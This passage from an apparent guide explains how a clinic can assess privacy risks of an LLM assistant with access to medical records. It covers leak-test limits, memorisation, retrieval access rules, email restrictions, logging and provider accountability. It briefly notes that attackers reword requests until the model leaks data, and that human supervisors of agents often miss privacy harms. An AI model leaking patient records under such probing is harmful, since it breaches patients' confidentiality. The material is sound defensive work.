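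- *Small groups.* If only 30 queries concerned psychiatric records, the limit for those records is also about 10%, whatever happened with the rest.
- *Imperfect checking.* If the checking program notices only half of the leaks, perhaps because it looks for exact copies, the limit doubles to 0.2%.
- *Attackers.* A determined person doesn't choose questions at random. They keep rewording a request until something works, and then use it again.
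- *Other exits.* A test that reads only the answers on the screen has no bearing on e-mails or logs.

The result may also change with a new model or a new batch of records, so the clinic should record the date and the versions next to the number.

### Matching safeguards to stages

The clinic's five main technical safeguards each work on particular stores. The table sets them against four of the risks.

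| Safeguard | 2. Model reproduces a letter | 5. Question fetches a forbidden record | 7. E-mail goes to the wrong person | 9. Others read the provider's logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing repeated text | Helps | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Private training | Helps | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Access rules on retrieval | No effect | Prevents it if the rules are right | Helps a little | Helps a little |
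| Limits on e-mail | No effect | No effect | Helps | No effect |
| Short retention | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps |

Private training and access rules protect different copies of Ana's letter. Even if private training leaves almost no trace of the letter in the model's parameters, the receptionist can still retrieve it from the records index with one question. Access rules can block that retrieval, but they don't remove anything the model memorized from the letter during training.

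*LLM in the Middle* (2025) makes a similar division in a table of safeguards. It assigns the cleaning of training data to one of six life-cycle phases and the monitoring of the running environment to another, while general good practice in security and privacy applies to all six. Tahera and colleagues argue that protecting any one phase alone is bound to fail, because a name missed during data preparation can be memorised in fine-tuning and appear in an answer. They base this on a literature review, not an experiment, but the clinic's own drawing includes that path.

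Some safeguards need adjusting for medical letters. Barberá and Popa-Fabre cite a finding that models generate a passage about a thousand times as often if it occurs ten times in the training data rather than once. Doctors often copy a patient's history from one letter into the next. Removing duplicate letters would leave those copies in place, so the clinic has to look for repeated paragraphs.

The noise added in private training can hide the patterns of rare diseases, as Tahera and colleagues warn, so the assistant may work less well for patients who have them. These patients are also the easiest to identify. The clinic might do better to fine-tune on invented letters instead of real ones. The assistant can already look up facts in the records, so fine-tuning is mainly useful for teaching it the clinic's style, and invented letters might be enough for that. They would remove most of risks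 2, 3 and 14, provided that nobody generates them by lightly rewording real ones.

The clinic should first limit the assistant to e-mailing addresses already in the patient's record, because that rule doesn't depend on a receptionist's attention, and keep human approval for the exceptions. The usual advice is to have a person approve every e-mail, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend human approval for actions with serious consequences. But Mireshghallah and Li cite research in which people who supervised agents were largely ineffective at spotting privacy harms, and a busy receptionist who approves 60 messages a day will probably stop reading them.

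The advice on logs also conflicts. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want a record of retrieved documents, tool use and approvals, so that staff can reconstruct an incident. Tahera and colleagues want logs to capture as little as possible. The clinic can follow most of both recommendations by logging a document's number instead of its text and deleting the entries after a fixed period.

Responsibility is harder to assign for the hosted model. Barberá and Popa-Fabre point out that organisations that rent a model often can't see its training data or detailed test results, yet remain responsible for risks they can't detect. If the provider won't answer a question, the clinic should enter "unknown" on the list rather than "low", which would be a guess in the provider's favour. It should also record the date it asked.

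### Signs of a poor list, and when to make a new one

Some faults are visible without any knowledge of the system:

- Every entry has an attacker, so the receptionist and the misdirected e-mail are missing.
- Entries are names of techniques, with no data and no reader.
- Memorisation, extraction and disclosure appear as three separate risks.
- Every risk has "medium" severity.
- A test has the result "passed", with no number of queries and no model version.
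- The person responsible is "IT" or "the provider".
- Nobody has rejected anything, which suggests that somebody copied the list from a survey.

The clinic should go back to the drawing, and not just add a line to the table, in any of these cases:

- The provider replaces the model, even if the product keeps its name.
- The clinic fine-tunes again or loads a new kind of record.
- The assistant gets a new tool, such as access to the appointment calendar.
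- The provider changes its terms, its subcontractors or its owner.
- Something goes wrong that no entry describes.
- A new group of people starts to use the assistant.

Opening the assistant to patients would be the biggest of these changes, because everyone who reads its answers now has a duty to keep patient information confidential.
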